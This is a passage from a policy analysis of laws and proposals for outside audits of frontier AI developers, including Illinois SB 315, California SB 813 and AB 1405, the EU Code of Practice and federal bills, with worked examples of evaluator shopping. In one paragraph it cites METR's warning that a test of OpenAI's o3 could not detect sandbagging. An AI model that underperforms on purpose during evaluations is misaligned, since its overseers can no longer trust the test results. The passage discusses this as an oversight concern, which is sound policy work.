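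METR's November assessment had a similar effect at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that after reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra had not worked on the assessment and was giving her own reading, but she was willing to say this publicly even though METR had more to lose at Anthropic than any other evaluator.

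Transluce's six weeks would end in late December if they began when OpenAI announced the agreement, and Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027. Apollo has said that both of its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

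## Laws that require or license outside audits

If evaluations are governed only by contracts, Anthropic and OpenAI can offer their next evaluators worse terms than their last. A law could set fixed terms. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, and California set up a system for approving auditors. But requiring audits can also make evaluator shopping worse.

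### What a legal duty does to the market

When audits are voluntary, developers that dislike scrutiny can skip them, so many of those that pay for one want to learn something. A legal requirement adds developers that only want the certificate. If the law lets them choose their auditor, they will look for the one that causes the least trouble. Kidd described this danger in 2023, before any such law existed.

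Suppose four out of ten developers want a rigorous audit and the other six want none. As in the earlier example, a rigorous evaluator finds 80% of serious flaws and a lenient one finds 30%. Without a law, four developers hire the rigorous evaluator, and audits find 32% of the serious flaws across all ten companies. If a law requires audits and the other six hire the lenient evaluator, that share rises to 50%, even though the average audit is less rigorous.

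The audit requirement helps in this case, but the gain may not last. If customers and officials cannot tell the two kinds of audit apart, the four careful developers have less reason to pay for the better one. If they also switch to the weaker kind, audits would find only 30% of flaws, slightly fewer than before the law. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits failed badly in much the same way.

### Regulatory markets

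In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private firms. The government would decide which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license firms whose methods could achieve them. Each AI company would choose a licensed regulator and follow its rules. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among these firms to produce better methods than officials could devise, because governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI.

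Private regulators could also compete by being lax. The main safeguard is that the government would keep checking whether each regulator achieved the required outcomes, and could suspend or withdraw the licence of one that did not. Regulators would have to be independent of the companies they oversee. A company could still switch to a cheaper or quicker regulator, but the new one would have to meet the same goals.

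This safeguard works best when failures are frequent enough to measure. Suppose a lax regulator oversees five AI developers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. There is about a 60% chance that none of them causes one in ten years (0.99 to the 50th power), so a government that looked only at outcomes would probably have no grounds to act against the regulator. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge the regulator's methods, which takes expertise that governments were already short of.

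### Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every "large frontier developer" to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The term covers a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The act passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026.

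Published summaries disagree about what the auditor must check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. DLA Piper (2026) limits the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks, and the text of the law supports the narrower reading. That section requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on each new model and make no misleading statements about its compliance. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. The audit also does not have to include any testing of models.

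Checking whether a developer keeps its own safety promises is still useful, and none of OpenAI's four agreements with embedded evaluators covers it. But the developer writes the promises. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the use of third parties to assess risks, but it sets no minimum standard for outside testing. A developer can therefore make even a strict auditor's review easier to pass by promising less. If it promises three days of outside testing and delivers three, it has complied, while a developer that promises eight weeks and delivers six has departed from its framework.

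No agency approves the auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit as long as the fee does not depend on the results.

These rules would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. It is less clear whether they would exclude a firm like Accenture, which does a lot of other business with Anthropic, because the Act does not define "financial interest". The rules also do not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

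The rules on access are stronger. The auditor must receive all the information it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read this information on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. In its report, the auditor must explain any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe its methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

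The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report in their possession from freedom of information requests, but its audit rules give them no right to obtain one.

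A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor that does poor work, and an unfavourable report would not stop a release. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* calls for laws that require outside audits and also force action on a bad result. The Illinois Act meets only the first of these demands.

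An annual audit reduces the pressure for speed because it doesn't have to delay a release. If the audits in the worked example caused no delay, and the developer still bore $200 million of the harm from a missed flaw, the rigorous audit would cost it $9 million and the lenient one $15.8 million, so it would choose the rigorous one.

Publishing audit findings helps the public, but it also gives developers a stronger reason to avoid auditors who find flaws, and this could reverse that choice. The example already includes a $50 million cost to the developer for each flaw found. If publishing a finding cost the developer more than another $136 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the lenient auditor would become cheaper again.

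### California approves auditors but does not require audits

California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the policy nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the original version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise.

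That presumption would have rewarded developers for choosing a lenient evaluator. If it had reduced the developer's share of the harm in the worked example from $200 million to $50 million, whichever evaluator issued the certificate, the developer's saving from choosing the lenient one would have risen from $5.2 million to $12.7 million.

Legislators later dropped the presumption. They instead proposed a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed those changes but still opposed the bill.

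A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems or developers. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, can manage conflicts of interest, and is free from operational or management control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", but payment may not depend on the result.

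The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, but it does not have to publish its findings about any company. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and doubts about its competence. These procedures are the law's main protection against poor work by IVOs, since it sets no fine for such work.

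Approval could still have some commercial value. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance fears this will push companies into audits that are supposed to be voluntary. It also complains that the law is unclear about who identifies a standard and how.

Several accounts of SB 813 need correcting:

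- GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law beneath a summary of an older version, and the summary still includes the abandoned commission.
- CIO Dive describes the law as establishing how organisations can assess AI for compliance with state law. The final text states that an organisation need not carry out such audits to become an IVO.
- The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says that the law takes effect on 1 January, but that is a year before the agency's deadline. The office also calls it the first such law in the nation, although Connecticut had enacted a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs in May.
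- *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats 2028 as the date by which IVOs must obtain approval. It is the agency's deadline for writing the criteria.

The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must first join a state register and pay an annual fee. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The agency will publish information about each auditor, and the public can report misconduct. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the attorney general.

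A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company it is auditing during the audit. This rule would have prohibited one METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic if METR's assessment had been a covered audit. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from working for the company in the 12 months before and after an audit. The final digest replaces those periods with a general ban on relationships that would reasonably seem to impair independence, so an auditor who had just left the company might be able to argue that the audit is allowed.

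The register will have little effect on frontier developers until they have to buy these audits. California and Illinois both require large developers to publish a safety framework, but of the two, only Illinois requires them to have their compliance with it audited. A state that combined Illinois's audit requirement with California's register and approval scheme would come much closer to what Hadfield and Clark proposed.

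### Europe's outside evaluations and their exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. Companies that sign the Code must let qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to testing them internally.

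The Code exempts a signatory from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

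The second exception is realistic, given how few groups can do this work. However, a developer that offered evaluators one week and harsh confidentiality terms might find none willing to do the work, and then use that to justify having no outside test. The European AI Office would need to look at what the developer had offered.

To qualify under the Code, evaluators must know the type of risk well, have experience testing models, protect their own systems and agree to keep commercial information confidential. They must also be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The developer still selects them, and the Code does not set up a common fund to pay them.

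In the worked example, the lenient evaluator would still be cheaper for the developer even if the 20 business days that the Code only suggests were a firm minimum. Its test would then cost the developer $23.8 million, compared with $25 million for the rigorous evaluator's. The saving would fall from $5.2 million to $1.2 million, and a small incentive, such as a discount on other insurance, could then change the developer's choice.

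| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit or outside test | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody | Signatories with systemic-risk models, subject to exceptions |
| Who approves the evaluator | Nobody | State agency, if the evaluator applies | State agency, through a compulsory register | Nobody in advance |
| Independence | No financial interest on either side | No operational or management dependence | No job talks during the audit; no impairing relationship | No financial, operational or management dependence |
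| Who pays | The developer may | The company assessed may, at market rates | No funding scheme | No funding scheme |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Criteria for approval | Register of auditors | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Sanction for poor work | None for the auditor | Loss of approval | Removal and referral | None for the evaluator |

### The Commission's own tests

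Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts, instead of relying on an evaluator chosen by the developer. It can do this when a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, far above any penalty in the Illinois law.

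In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would use these powers. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) is a response from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Under the draft, the Commission could inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the computers that run it, and could get every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It could also make the developer switch off any logging that would let the developer monitor the test.

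This is a legal power to get employee-like access, which METR and Apollo had to negotiate for. Uuk supports it and cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, where METR warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. He also wants the rules to cover versions of a model without safeguards, since testing only the released version may not show what the model can do.

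The draft is weaker on the other conditions for a good test. It sets no minimum length for tests and does not require the Commission to publish its findings. When appointing experts, the Commission must consider their links to the developer over the previous 12 months, but the draft does not require experts to declare their interests. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the past five years.

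Uuk recommends public declarations and a 12-month ban on joining a developer after an evaluation. He would let experts come straight from developers until August 2028, because so few other people can do the work. After that, any conflict of interest in the previous year would disqualify an expert. This is a sensible way to increase the supply of evaluators, but it would give the Commission its least independent experts in the first two years of its enforcement powers.

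### An accord and two bills in Washington

The American federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force, so a signatory could legally replace a strict auditor with a lenient one or stop using one. Its advantage is that it can take effect sooner than the Illinois audits, which do not begin until 2028.

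The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go much further. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, it would require the largest frontier developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would develop the methods and standards. By October the bill had not advanced.

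The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, also provides for assessments twice a year, with CAISI issuing the licences. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might attract firms that fear ruin over an honest mistake, but it would also protect careless firms, and competition on price and speed is likely to lead to careless work. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

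Developers can meet some of the Illinois law's requirements by complying with a federal regime that the state has designated, provided that the regime includes outside audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. Congress could raise the standard for everyone, or it could override the state law and replace the existing audit duty with a weaker one.

### The case for IVOs

Fathom argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that AI evaluation is a young, growing field that lacks the institutions needed for people to trust it. The companies it interviewed do impressive work on managing their AI systems but have to build their methods largely from scratch. They have no shared standards or independent verification to show customers that their systems are trustworthy. A licence could signal this to customers, and private experts could revise their methods faster than a legislature could revise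 a law. Fathom says it accepts no corporate money.

In Fathom's own polling, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. This support makes laws easier to pass, but respondents who had just heard a short description of an IVO could not know whether a particular licence would exclude weak evaluators.

*Key Institutional Considerations* supports IVOs but warns that lawmakers are moving faster than anyone can properly design these organizations. Rumman Chowdhury, one of its four contributors, may benefit from demand for IVOs because her company evaluates AI. The paper recommends giving a separate body the power to approve and monitor IVOs. Before testing, an IVO would record which version of the system it will examine, the question it aims to answer, its methods and the evidence it needs. Readers could then tell planned tests from later exploration, and an evaluator could not quietly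 drop a test that produced an awkward result.

If the developer refused to hand over some of this evidence, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision on whether it had to. The paper cites Michigan's unemployment insurance agency as an example of what can happen without such a power. The agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditors asked for data, the agency could not provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which weakened the audits.

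The most useful recommendation may be to make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding. If an evaluator must either pass or fail a developer, and can fail it only with proof of a fault, the developer can pass by hiding that proof. If the evaluator can also report insufficient evidence, a developer that hides evidence no longer passes. Financial auditors already do something similar when they issue a "disclaimer of opinion" because they cannot obtain enough evidence to judge a company's accounts. The Illinois law does not mention disclaimers, but its reference to generally accepted auditing standards may allow them.

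A finding of insufficient evidence would deter developers only if it had consequences. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. A licensing body would also have to watch for evaluators that used the finding to avoid giving a client bad news.

The paper proposes limiting each finding to a stated version, use and setting, so that a company cannot present one good result as approval of its whole business. The licensing body would see the full report, while the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. The developer could dispute the result or fix the fault, after which the IVO would test again, and any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record.

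### Capture and the shortage of auditors

Licensing gives companies a new way to influence audits, because the licensing criteria affect every audit. California's law requires the working groups that advise its agency to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know things that officials don't, and rivals may expose each other's self-serving proposals. But the companies also share an interest in tests that are quick and easy to pass.

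*Key Institutional Considerations* argues that the choice of risks can be a less obvious form of capture. Most American laws and bills on IVOs deal with frontier models and catastrophes. The paper argues that developers favour this focus and that it neglects the ordinary harms of AI in places such as hospitals and hiring offices. An evaluator could be formally independent of developers and still spend its time on questions they had chosen. Illinois has a reason for its narrower aim, since a catastrophe would do harm that no company could pay for, but its audits will be of little help to a hospital deciding whether to buy a product.

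The Business Software Alliance makes the opposite complaint, that the state is acting too early. It says that auditing methods are still developing, and that SB 813 does not require minimum experience, an independent check of an applicant's methods, or accreditation. An approved but incompetent IVO could therefore mislead customers and courts. The association represents companies that would rather assess themselves, but its criticism of the criteria is sound. The agency could address it by requiring a test like those forensic laboratories take, in which applicants have to find faults that the examiners already know about.

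The shortage of auditors makes strict criteria harder to apply. A state that approved only two IVOs would hesitate to remove one, especially if the law required every developer to have an audit that year. The paper adds that today's evaluators and developers' staff often think alike about AI risk. Evaluators with the same background may miss the same problems, so adding more of them would increase competition without adding much scrutiny.

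Large accounting and consulting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. In Illinois, they could ease the shortage by hiring technical experts as contractors, which the law permits. But this would also make more likely the scenario that Orpheus16 imagined in 2023, in which a respected consulting firm wins the market with standards that barely address catastrophic risk.

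### Price, speed, leniency and access

These laws help most with evaluators' access. Illinois gives auditors a right to the material they need, and the EU's draft gives the Commission's experts much the same access as employees have. Evaluators with a legal right to access do not have to accept less access to win work.

Europe's 20 business days would help reduce time pressure on evaluations if they were a firm minimum. Illinois avoids this pressure by separating its audit from the release date, but a yearly audit can come long after a dangerous model is released.

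None of the laws sets a minimum price for an audit. California's reference to reasonable market rates would not have prevented the failure in Gujarat, where the market rate was well below the cost of an honest audit. The bans on payment by result still allow a developer to reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again the next year.

California's threat to remove bad auditors is the most direct measure against leniency, but its effect depends on whether the agency looks for them. Neither California nor Illinois provides for routine second audits like Gujarat's back-checks, so officials may learn of a weak audit only from a whistleblower or after an accident.

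Illinois could reduce auditors' leniency without creating a new institution. Under the Act, large developers already share the cost of administering it through fees to the emergency management agency. If legislators let that agency choose the auditors and pay them from those fees, developers could no longer reward lenient auditors. The agency could start by assigning a second auditor to one developer a year, which would require far fewer qualified people than checking every developer.
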